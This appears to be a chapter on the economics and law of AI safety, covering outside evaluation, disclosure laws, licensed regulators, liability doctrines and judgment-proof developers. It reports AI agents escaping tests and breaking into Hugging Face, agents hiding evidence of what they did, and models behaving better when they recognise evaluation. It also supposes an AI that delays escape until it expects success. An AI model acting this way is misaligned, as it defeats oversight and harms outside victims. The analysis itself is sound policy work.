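In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the agreements fell short of what Altman had promised. He also pointed out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. A company that grants access voluntarily can decide how much to grant. GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least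 every quarter, but no customer has the bargaining power to insist on that.

Even when an evaluator has money and full access, the model may behave differently under test. Volkswagen deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the car's exhaust during them. AI models can learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from their users, when they recognise that they are being evaluated. An agent that cheats in 1% of tests might then cheat in 5% of real jobs. If this gap differs between models, tests could rank them in the wrong order, and customers would pay more for the worse agent.

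### Work that nobody checks

The buyers discussed so far want to check but can't. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that buyers will increasingly be able to check but choose not to. In their model, the cost of having an AI agent do a piece of work falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the work falls slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

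Suppose a company has an agent write a piece of software for $1, and checking it properly would take $30 worth of a skilled person's time. Unchecked, the software has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that does $1,000 of damage, an expected loss of $50. The check is therefore worth its cost to society as a whole. But if 80% of the damage would fall on other people, the company expects to lose only $10 and skips the check. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Trojan Horse" externality, in which each company keeps the savings while hidden faults build up in systems that everyone uses.

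Catalini and colleagues expect the shortage of checkers to get worse. Companies hand entry-level work to agents, so fewer juniors gain the experience they need to become competent checkers. Experienced staff meanwhile teach the agents what they know. Catalini and colleagues also think that using one AI to check another creates false confidence, because the two may share blind spots.

The argument rests on a theoretical model that assumes checking stays expensive, which may not hold in some fields. Proof-checking programs can verify mathematics and some software with little human time, and two AI systems from different developers may be less likely to miss the same errors than two copies of one system. The externality also shrinks when the damage stays inside the company. A bank, for example, has a strong reason to check the work of an agent that could lose the bank's own money. The argument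 is strongest for faults that appear late and outside the company, such as a security hole in software that thousands of others install.

Catalini and colleagues want governments to fund the means of checking as a public good and to make companies liable for rare but very large losses. Neither measure requires an official to inspect an AI model.

### Disclosure and audit laws

Several American states have gone further and made disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), SB 53 requires large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Compulsory disclosure fixes a weak point in Grossman's argument, since a company can no longer stay silent and hope that nobody notices. The whistleblower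 rules matter because employees are often the only people who can tell whether the published framework describes what the company does.

The law makes each company publish a framework, but the company writes its own and the law doesn't require it to be good. A customer still can't derive a 1% or 2% risk from it. Once the framework is published, though, journalists, courts and rival companies can hold the developer to it.

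New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and the state has opened a register of the developers it covers. Its fines look small, at up to $1 million for a first violation. If admitting an incident would cost the company in the running example 1% of its $1.8 billion in sales, it would lose $18 million by reporting the incident and at most $1 million in fines by hiding it. Hiding it is still risky, because an employee may speak up and a company that hid an accident will look worse to a jury.

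Illinois was the first state to require someone other than the developer to do the checking. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, reports that large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. The worry is that the company hires and pays its own auditor. Arthur Andersen earned about as much from consulting for the energy company Enron as from auditing its accounts, and approved those accounts until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded in 2002 by limiting such consulting and setting up a board to inspect auditors. An AI audit requirement may need the same safeguards, and it will need more qualified auditors than exist today.

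The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported the deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled. OpenAI presented its four assessors as fulfilling the accord.

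The accord's defenders can say that it moved faster than any statute and reached all six companies at once, whichever state they operate in. But buyers may not be able to see much of it. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, reported that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models in August but was not releasing it to the public. Voluntary schemes can also weaken support for binding rules. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, warn that such schemes create an appearance of accountability without the substance.

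The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can compel companies to hand over documents. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency had sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. This is the public response closest to what a minimal state would do, because even Nozick's night-watchman state protects people from fraud, and a company that advertises a safeguard it does not have is deceiving its customers.

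Anthropic says the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. Another objection is that punishing false safety claims leads companies to make fewer claims. California's and New York's laws partly address this by requiring the largest developers to publish something, and the threat of a fraud case gives them a reason to make it true.

### Licensing the checkers

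Hadfield would start with a national register of the most capable models. Developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, how large each model is, what data went into it, which tests they ran and what risks they know of. They would not have to meet any standard. Businesses that buy access to a model would have to check that it is registered, much as employers check a worker's right to work. Customers would never see the details, but if the government learned of a serious danger, it could quickly stop sales by suspending the registration.

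Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets, in which government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that show they can achieve them. AI companies, including Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience, and the licence would keep quality from falling below what the public requires. The government would audit the results and could withdraw a licence.

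They expect this to draw into checking the talent and investment that public agencies have trouble attracting. Their example for the most capable models is the risk that someone uses one to make a biological weapon. Developers would have to hire a licensed firm to attack the model's safeguards, and a government panel of experts would judge whether the firm's methods justify high confidence in the result.

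A private regulator might win customers by being lenient. Credit rating agencies rated mortgage securities for the banks that sold them, and many of those securities collapsed in 2008. Hadfield and Clark reply that the agencies were shielded from liability for their errors and faced no formal government oversight. They also treat the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a failure of a badly underfunded public overseer. In their scheme, officials would watch perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies, and the regulators would have a reason to expose rivals who cheat. They concede that the scheme would fail if the government lacked the money or the will to revoke a licence.

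The small number of AI companies is a harder problem to solve. The White House accord covers six. If three regulators divided them equally, each would have two clients and would lose half its income by offending one. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market with only two or three developers could not support real competition among regulators, but suggest that a global market would add scale. Their model looks more promising for AI in banks, cars or hiring, where there are many companies to regulate.

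The scheme also works better where officials can count failures. A government can compare regulators by accidents per million miles, but not by rare disasters. Among 100 releases of products like the one in the running example, it would expect two disasters at a 2% risk and one at a 1% risk, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. For such risks, the panel of experts has to judge methods instead of results, which brings back some of the guesswork the scheme was supposed to avoid.

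Hadfield and Freedman describe a lighter version that relies on the courts. Freedman heads an organisation that promotes licensed verification. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a developer took reasonable care if it submitted to a licensed verifier, and a victim who sued would have to overcome that presumption. This would give companies a reason to seek verification without requiring it. It could also protect a company whose verifier was careless, and the victim would then have to show what the verifier had missed.

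## Harm to outsiders and what the courts can do

In the running example, suppose the $10 billion of harm falls on 100 million people who never bought the product, at $100 each. A disaster would now cost the customers nothing, so they pay the full $20 whether or not the company installs the $40 million safeguard. The company takes in $2 billion either way, so its share of the harm, *s*, is zero, and it skips the safeguard.

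### Taxes and bargains

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the English economist Arthur Pigou proposed that the government tax an activity by the amount of harm it does to other people. One of his examples was sparks from railway engines, which burned nearby woods. Under such a tax, the AI company would owe $200 million without the safeguard and $100 million with it, so spending $40 million on the safeguard would save it $100 million in tax. But the tax office would have to know whether the risk is 2% or 1% before anything had gone wrong, and nobody can yet measure such risks for AI agents.

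Ronald Coase disputed the need for such taxes in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If the whole $10 billion of harm threatened one large firm, that firm would gain $100 million from the safeguard, and installing it would cost the AI company $40 million. The firm could pay the AI company any amount in between to install it. If the law instead made the AI company pay for the harm, it would install the safeguard at its own expense. The AI company installs the safeguard under either rule, and the rule determines only who pays for it.

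Coase knew that bargaining usually costs something. Each of the 100 million strangers gains $1 from the safeguard, and 40 cents from each would pay for it, but finding them all and collecting the money would probably cost more than the remaining 60 cents per person. Anyone who refused to pay would get the same protection as the others. Victims also do not know who they are before the accident. Hugging Face, for example, had no reason in the spring of 2026 to open talks with OpenAI about agents that would break into its systems in July.

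Liability works like Pigou's tax charged after the event. A court makes the company pay for damage that has already happened, so the court does not have to estimate the chance of a disaster in advance. The company makes that estimate instead, because it knows it may have to pay.

### Two rules of liability

Under *strict liability*, the company pays for harm it caused, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand treated a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The safeguard costs $40 million and prevents $100 million in expected harm, so a company that skipped it would be negligent.

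| Rule | Company's expected cost without the safeguard | Company's expected cost with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $40 million |
| Negligence | $200 million | $40 million |
| Strict liability | $200 million | $140 million |

Either rule leads the company to install the safeguard, but $100 million of expected harm remains afterwards. Under negligence the victims bear that harm, because the company did what the court would have required, while under strict liability the company bears it.

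The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much risky activity companies undertake. Suppose the product would earn $120 million before safety spending and $80 million after the company pays for the safeguard, but would still cause $100 million of expected harm to strangers. Under negligence, the company keeps the $80 million and releases the product, leaving people as a whole $20 million worse off. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $20 million and would hold the product back. Courts applying negligence could in theory ask whether the company should have released the product at all, but they mostly ask whether it released it carefully.

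Strict liability can also block releases that would do more good than harm. If users value the product at $50 million more than they pay for it, the release makes society $30 million better off, but the company still cancels it because it cannot collect that $50 million. For AI systems that help with medicine or research, the benefits that the company does not capture could be very large.

Negligence is harder for courts to apply because they have to know what the safeguard costs and how much it reduces the risk. It also tends to reward only the precautions that a court would think of. If the usual way of containing AI agents already counts as reasonable, a company gains little from looking for a better one. Partly for this reason, the law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that American courts should treat training and deploying the most capable models as an abnormally dangerous activity.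 Courts already apply strict liability to such activities, and the standard example is blasting with explosives.

### Courts or regulators

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell argued that the choice between lawsuits and rules depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

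Companies usually know their own products better than officials do, which favours liability. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, which no official could have known without being told. But OpenAI also says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Shavell accepted that a public agency may know more when understanding a risk requires specialised research. An agency that collected incident reports from every developer might well understand rare failures better than any single developer.

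Ability to pay favours regulation when the possible damage exceeds what a company owns, as $10 billion would for most AI start-ups.

Regulation also has an advantage when a company might escape a lawsuit. Victims may not sue because each has lost too little, because the harm appears years later, or because they cannot tell who caused it. If they trace only three disasters in ten to the company, its expected damages are $60 million without the safeguard and $30 million with it. The safeguard saves the company $30 million in damages but costs $40 million, so the company will not install it even under strict liability, unless courts multiply the damages to make up for the disasters that victims cannot trace.

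Victims of AI agents can have trouble finding out who harmed them. According to a Chinese-language report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), OpenAI's agents tried to hide evidence of what they had done at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching its own records after it heard about OpenAI's. If Anthropic had not searched, or had not told anyone, the victims might never have known whom to sue. Laws that require companies to report incidents therefore make lawsuits work better.

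Liability is often cheaper to run than inspection, because courts do nothing until somebody suffers harm. If each release carries a 2% risk of harm, about 98 in 100 produce no case, whereas an inspector has to look at all of them. This difference matters much more for the many thousands of businesses that use the most capable models than for the handful of companies that make them.

Shavell concluded that regulation and liability should often work together, with regulation setting a minimum and liability giving companies a reason to exceed it. For frontier developers, two of his four criteria favour regulation and the other two are more evenly balanced than usual, so his test doesn't support relying on liability alone. It supports doing so more strongly for an ordinary firm whose AI agent loses a client's booking.

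### A lawsuit over an escaped agent

The break-ins of 2026 show what a victim has to prove. OpenAI's escaped test agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July. California counts hundreds of agents in the attack, while 葉 cites a figure of about 1,200 from a Senate hearing. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that the agents also hacked a customer of a second company, Modal Labs.

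Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

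Someone suing for negligence must first show that the company owed them a *duty* of care. Courts usually find one when a company's own conduct foreseeably puts strangers at risk of injury or property damage, but are much less willing to do so for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's highest court ruled on a gas leak in Los Angeles that had driven thousands of residents from their homes. It held that local businesses could not recover the income they lost, because the leak had not injured anyone in them or damaged their property. The cost of investigating a break-in and changing passwords looks more like that lost income than like property damage.

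This could matter a great deal in a larger incident. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, gave the example of an agent that shuts down a bank so that people can't get their money. He thinks the people who made the agent should be responsible. Under ordinary negligence law, many of the bank's customers might get no compensation.

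The victim must next show a *breach*, meaning that the company took less than reasonable care. Courts can understand a mistake like Anthropic's faulty set-up, because showing that a supposedly closed environment was open doesn't require explaining how a neural network works. California argues that OpenAI tested advanced models without enough safeguards and monitoring, and that earlier incidents made the attack foreseeable. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory faces.

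OpenAI's reply may not help it much in court. In a 1932 case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Still, the fact that the problem is common is some evidence that it is hard to solve, and a company does not breach its duty by failing to take a precaution that nobody has invented.

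*Causation* is easier to prove in these cases than in most AI disputes. OpenAI built the agents, ran them and chose the test, so it cannot blame a customer. A company might still argue that the AI acted on its own, but a California law in effect from January 2026 bars that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI.

A victim who claims negligence must also show that the missing precaution led to the harm, and this can defeat a good claim. The safeguard in the example would prevent half of all disasters, so a victim with no other evidence cannot show that it would more likely than not have prevented this one. If courts always reasoned that way, the company would never pay, and it would skip the safeguard. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the agent did the damage.

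A real case would have better evidence than averages, because agents leave logs that an expert could use to check whether a monitor would have caught the agent. But the company holds the logs. California subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 and says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A private victim, with less money and no subpoena power before filing suit, would probably have done worse.

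The last element is *damages*, the loss that the victim can prove in money. Somebody also has to be willing to sue for them. On 29 September, a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed the first of two California lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack. It argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The state itself filed the second on 16 November. A company that has suffered a break-in may prefer not to sue, particularly if it does business with AI developers. Plaintiffs may also be able to sue the breached company, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

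The state's case avoids some of these hurdles. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing and of creating a public nuisance, an old claim that lets officials sue over harm to the community. The state wants a court order, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. Counting each of the 80 incidents once would bring the fines to only $200,000. But courts can also count each misleading communication, as a California court did when it applied the same fine to Johnson & Johnson and ordered the company to pay hundreds of millions of dollars over its pelvic mesh implants.

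The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) makes the externality argument in a politician's words, objecting that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. But it took a public official to bring that argument to court, so even the liability route depended on the state to bring the case as well as to provide neutral judges.

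### The intent problem

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, lets victims sue and counts the cost of responding to a break-in as a loss. In those respects it seems a better fit than negligence. But it covers only people who access a computer intentionally, and it expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software. Lack of intent is therefore a defence in a hacking case, and Fortune reported that at a security conference in August, OpenAI's staff repeatedly described the agents as acting in a way the company "did not intend".

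Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company can be liable under the act when the bad actor is an autonomous agent. No court has decided how to find intent in such a case. On 5 August an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a hacking claim against the AI company Perplexity, but Perplexity's agents were working for human users, so the ruling settles little about agents that nobody directed. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in Britain too, where the 1990 hacking law may not cover the negligent or reckless release of a dangerous system.

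Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains that it arises in criminal law when the developer could not predict what the agent would do, the user did not ask for it, and the agent has no mind that a court could find guilty. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Weil reached the same conclusion, warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, but "no one could be liable".

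Weil's remark is too strong as a statement about every possible case. A careless developer can still be liable for negligence, and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that state tort law and the ban on deceptive trade practices offer a basis for holding AI companies to account. The remark fits best where the loss is purely financial, nobody intended it and the developer took reasonable care. An agent that defrauds a pensioner while trying to meet a sales target might meet all three conditions. If a human employee did that, the employer would normally have to pay, because the employee committed a wrong on the job. An AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong, so there is no liability to pass on to the employer.

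The non-profit's lawsuit tries to get round the problem by using California's own hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a system "or causes" someone else's system to be accessed. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the group also relies on the new state law that bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy. That law removes a defence, but it does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The 80 earlier incidents may be more useful for that, because a company that keeps running tests after so many escapes arguably knows that another will follow, even if it does not know where.

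### Chatbots and minors

Courts have had more time to consider harm to chatbot users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, and Google, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims go ahead. She also treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, so product liability law could apply to them. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

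Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him and steered him away from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Causation is much harder to settle here than at Hugging Face, because a person made the final decision. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025. Florida has since become the first state to sue the company, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office).

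Both companies changed their products before any verdict. OpenAI launched parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. These changes give some support to Hawley's view that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful. But in the same months the Senate held a hearing, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry and California passed a law on companion chatbots, so nobody can say how much of the change the lawsuits caused.

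Most of these victims were users, but two other cases concern outsiders. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. A San Francisco woman suing as Jane Doe makes a similar claim about a man who targeted her. She alleges that OpenAI's safety systems had closed his account, that employees reopened it, and that the company did nothing after she warned it.

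Ordinarily, nobody has a duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court made an exception for a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. Doe's lawyers need a similar exception. The comparison is plausible because she alleges that the company had flagged the man and had heard from her directly. A company that had never noticed him would be easier to defend, so a duty that depends on noticing could reward companies for looking less closely at what their users write.

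These cases give some support to *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), which argues that general legal principles already cope with new technology and that hurried statutes do more harm. A judge applied old product liability law to a chatbot without a new statute from Congress. The intent problem also supports the argument, because it comes from the hacking act, which legislators wrote for one technology and which Dickinson uses as a case study of what goes wrong. But case law depends on decided cases, and the Garcia settlement left no appeal ruling for others to rely on. If defendants settle the claims they expect to lose, the law on AI may stay unclear for many years.

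### Bills in Congress and the European directive

The *AI Agent Accountability Act*, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, would amend the hacking act. Graham (2026) reported its introduction on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. According to 葉, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. The developer rule would close the intent gap by using a negligence standard, so a careful developer would still owe nothing.

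Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, chose strict liability in her draft *CLAIM Act*. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. It would also hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Neither proposal has become law. Of the two, Trahan's would reach Weil's hardest cases and put more pressure on a company to ask whether it should run a risky test at all.

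Other bills deal with consumer products. One, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, which would settle the question the Garcia judge had to answer herself. Another, from Hawley, would ban AI companions for minors. It passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

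The administration's position is less clear. Bessent and Sacks present liability as the best guarantee of safety. But The Fulcrum reports that the White House framework of March 2026 advised Congress to avoid open-ended liability rules and not to hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools. If liability is meant to replace regulation, it has to cover at least the harms that regulation would have covered, and the March framework would narrow it.

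The European Union has gone furthest. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, covers products, including software and AI, that reach the market after that date. A company is liable for harm from a defective product, including medically recognised psychological injury, even if it was not careless. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where the technology is too complex for a victim to prove the case fully, showing that a defect or a causal link is likely can be enough.

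Companies can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. It could shield AI developers from much of their liability, since they often cannot explain what went wrong in a model even afterwards.

The directive would help a teenager harmed by a chatbot much more than it would help Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes damage to property and data used solely for professional purposes. It also covers only products that a company has put on the market, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. A European company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have to rely on its own country's ordinary negligence law.

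## Damage too large to pay for and too rare to price

A court can order a company to pay $10 billion but can collect only what the company has. Suppose the AI company in the running example has $3 billion to lose and is strictly liable. Without the $40 million safeguard, it has a 2% chance of losing $3 billion, an expected cost of $60 million. The safeguard would halve that cost, saving the company $30 million. That is less than the price of the safeguard, so the company skips it, even though skipping it adds $100 million to the expected harm.

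Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed *judgment-proof* people and companies, those that cannot pay the full damages a court could award. They need not be poor. In his example, someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm acts as if the harm were only $30,000. Strict liability would make the safeguard worth buying only if the AI company had at least $4 billion to lose. Most start-ups, and most businesses that build products on other companies' models, have far less.

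Even a very large company has too little incentive to prevent a disaster that would cause more damage than it could pay for. Cutting the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2% to 1% is worth $10 billion to society, but a company with $300 billion to lose would spend at most $3 billion on it. The company's market value may also overstate what it could lose to victims' claims, because much of an AI company's value is expected future profit, which a disaster could wipe out before any victim was compensated.

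Shavell showed that judgment-proof companies also take on too many risky projects. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage, because it can't lose more than $100 million. The AI company would likewise release the product without the safeguard if it expected to earn more than $60 million, even though the expected harm is $200 million.

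The negligence rule handles this problem better than strict liability does. Under negligence, a company that buys the safeguard is free from liability, so it will spend $40 million on the safeguard to avoid an expected $60 million in liability. Negligence gives a company enough reason to buy the safeguard if it has at least $2 billion, whereas strict liability does so only at $4 billion or more. This somewhat weakens the case for strict liability, at least for mid-sized developers, although negligence is harder for courts to apply.

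Such a company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Without the safeguard, full cover at a fair price would cost $200 million, and 70% of that would pay for harm that the victims would otherwise bear. Governments can make insurance compulsory, and Shavell considered several other remedies. A rule that only companies with at least $10 billion may operate would shut out a start-up that could easily pay its $100 million of expected harm. Holding parent companies and shareholders liable helps if they control what the company does. Direct safety rules work if officials know which precautions to require, though a company that follows them still pays nothing for the remaining harm. The threat of prison can deter people who have no money to lose.

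Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* that judgment-proof companies do not always take too little care and may take too much. If a company goes bankrupt, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to its victims, so its owners bear only part of the cost. At a 50% chance of ruin, a dollar of care costs the owners an expected 50 cents. At the 1% risk in the running example, this effect lowers the owners' expected cost of the $40 million safeguard by only $400,000.

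van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, replied that sensible owners would not leave spare money in a company that might go bankrupt. They would pay it out to themselves as dividends, and then each dollar spent on care would cost them a full dollar again. Their reply suits an established company better than an AI start-up, which usually keeps the money it raises and spends it on growth. Even so, Beard's effect matters only when ruin is fairly likely, so Shavell's conclusion holds for rare disasters.

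### How companies responded to liability

Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that cause disease years after exposure, a delay that gives a company time to move the dangerous work into a small separate firm. They analysed small firms entering the American economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked the tougher liability rules of the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky industries. This is indirect evidence of evasion, because entry figures cannot show why anyone founded a particular firm.

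The oil trade provides more direct evidence. In 1990 Congress effectively removed the limits on what shippers could owe for oil spills in American waters. Van 't Veld and his colleagues describe how some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies that owned one ship each. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil during the voyage, and bear the risk, for 10 cents a barrel. The share of tankers trading with the United States that belonged to single-ship companies rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991, though most of that period came before the law.

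An AI developer could do something similar by leaving the riskiest uses of its models to small firms that cannot pay for the damage they cause. But *Liability and organizational choice* explains that a nearly insolvent contractor takes less care, and the extra accidents can cost the company that hired it more than it saved.

The best evidence on how required cover affects drillers' care comes from Texas, where a 2001 law required oil and gas drillers to arrange private cover for environmental damage beyond their own assets. From March 2002, each driller had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, in a month the state had assigned. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used this staggered start to compare drillers that already had cover with those that did not yet have to comply.

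In a normal year about 10% of drillers left the industry, and the requirement raised this by 5 to 7 percentage points. Among the smallest fifth, the share leaving rose from about 17% the year before to 28% that year, while among the largest fifth it was about 7% in both years. Boomhower also found that the number of unsealed wells abandoned by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout estimates are the weakest, because blowouts are rare and Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual firms.

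The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) adds that the drillers with the worst records left the market and that violations by large drillers barely changed. Shavell's theory predicts this, since large drillers already had enough to lose.

But drillers found other ways around the problem. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed wells that changed hands in four states between 1992 and 2023. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), owners were 5 percentage points less likely to have sealed a disused well five years later if it had been sold, and small buyers were especially unlikely to seal them. Some sales make sense because a small firm with lower costs can keep an old well running longer.

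Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, and insurers in Texas could look up a driller's safety record before setting a price. AI regulators lack this advantage because nobody has comparable records for $10 billion AI disasters.

### Charging for the warning accident

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. He therefore proposes collecting money earlier, while the company can still pay, through *punitive damages* for smaller accidents that arise from the same danger. A defendant pays these damages on top of compensation.

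Suppose the safeguard also cuts the chance of a $100 million warning accident from 20% to 10%. This lowers the compensation the company expects to pay by another $10 million, so the safeguard now saves it $40 million, exactly what it costs. But the safeguard prevents $110 million of expected harm, so the company's incentive is still $70 million too small. If courts add a $700 million punitive award to every warning accident, the safeguard saves the company another $70 million, 10% of $700 million. The company then gains as much from the safeguard as society does, and it can pay the $800 million in compensation and punitive damages out of its $3 billion.

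American law does not currently allow this in most cases because it greatly restricts punitive damages, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The $700 million award is only seven times the compensation. But if the possible disaster could cause $100 billion in damage, the award would have to be $9.7 billion, 97 times the compensation and more than three times what the company owns.

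The remedy also depends on warning accidents being fairly common. If the safeguard cut the chance of a warning accident from 0.2% to 0.1%, the award would have to be $70 billion. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with risks that produce no warning shots. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents suggest that some dangers give warnings. But an AI system that intends to escape control, and understands that a failed attempt would expose it, has a reason to wait until it expects to succeed.

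A company could also prevent the warning accidents and leave the larger danger in place. Suppose a $5 million filter halves the chance of the $100 million accident but does nothing about the $10 billion one. The filter saves the company $80 million in expected payments, so the company buys it and still has no reason to buy the safeguard. Weil agrees that this is a problem, and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also reduce the big risk. A court would then have to decide how closely the two are connected, relying on experts who have never seen the big accident.

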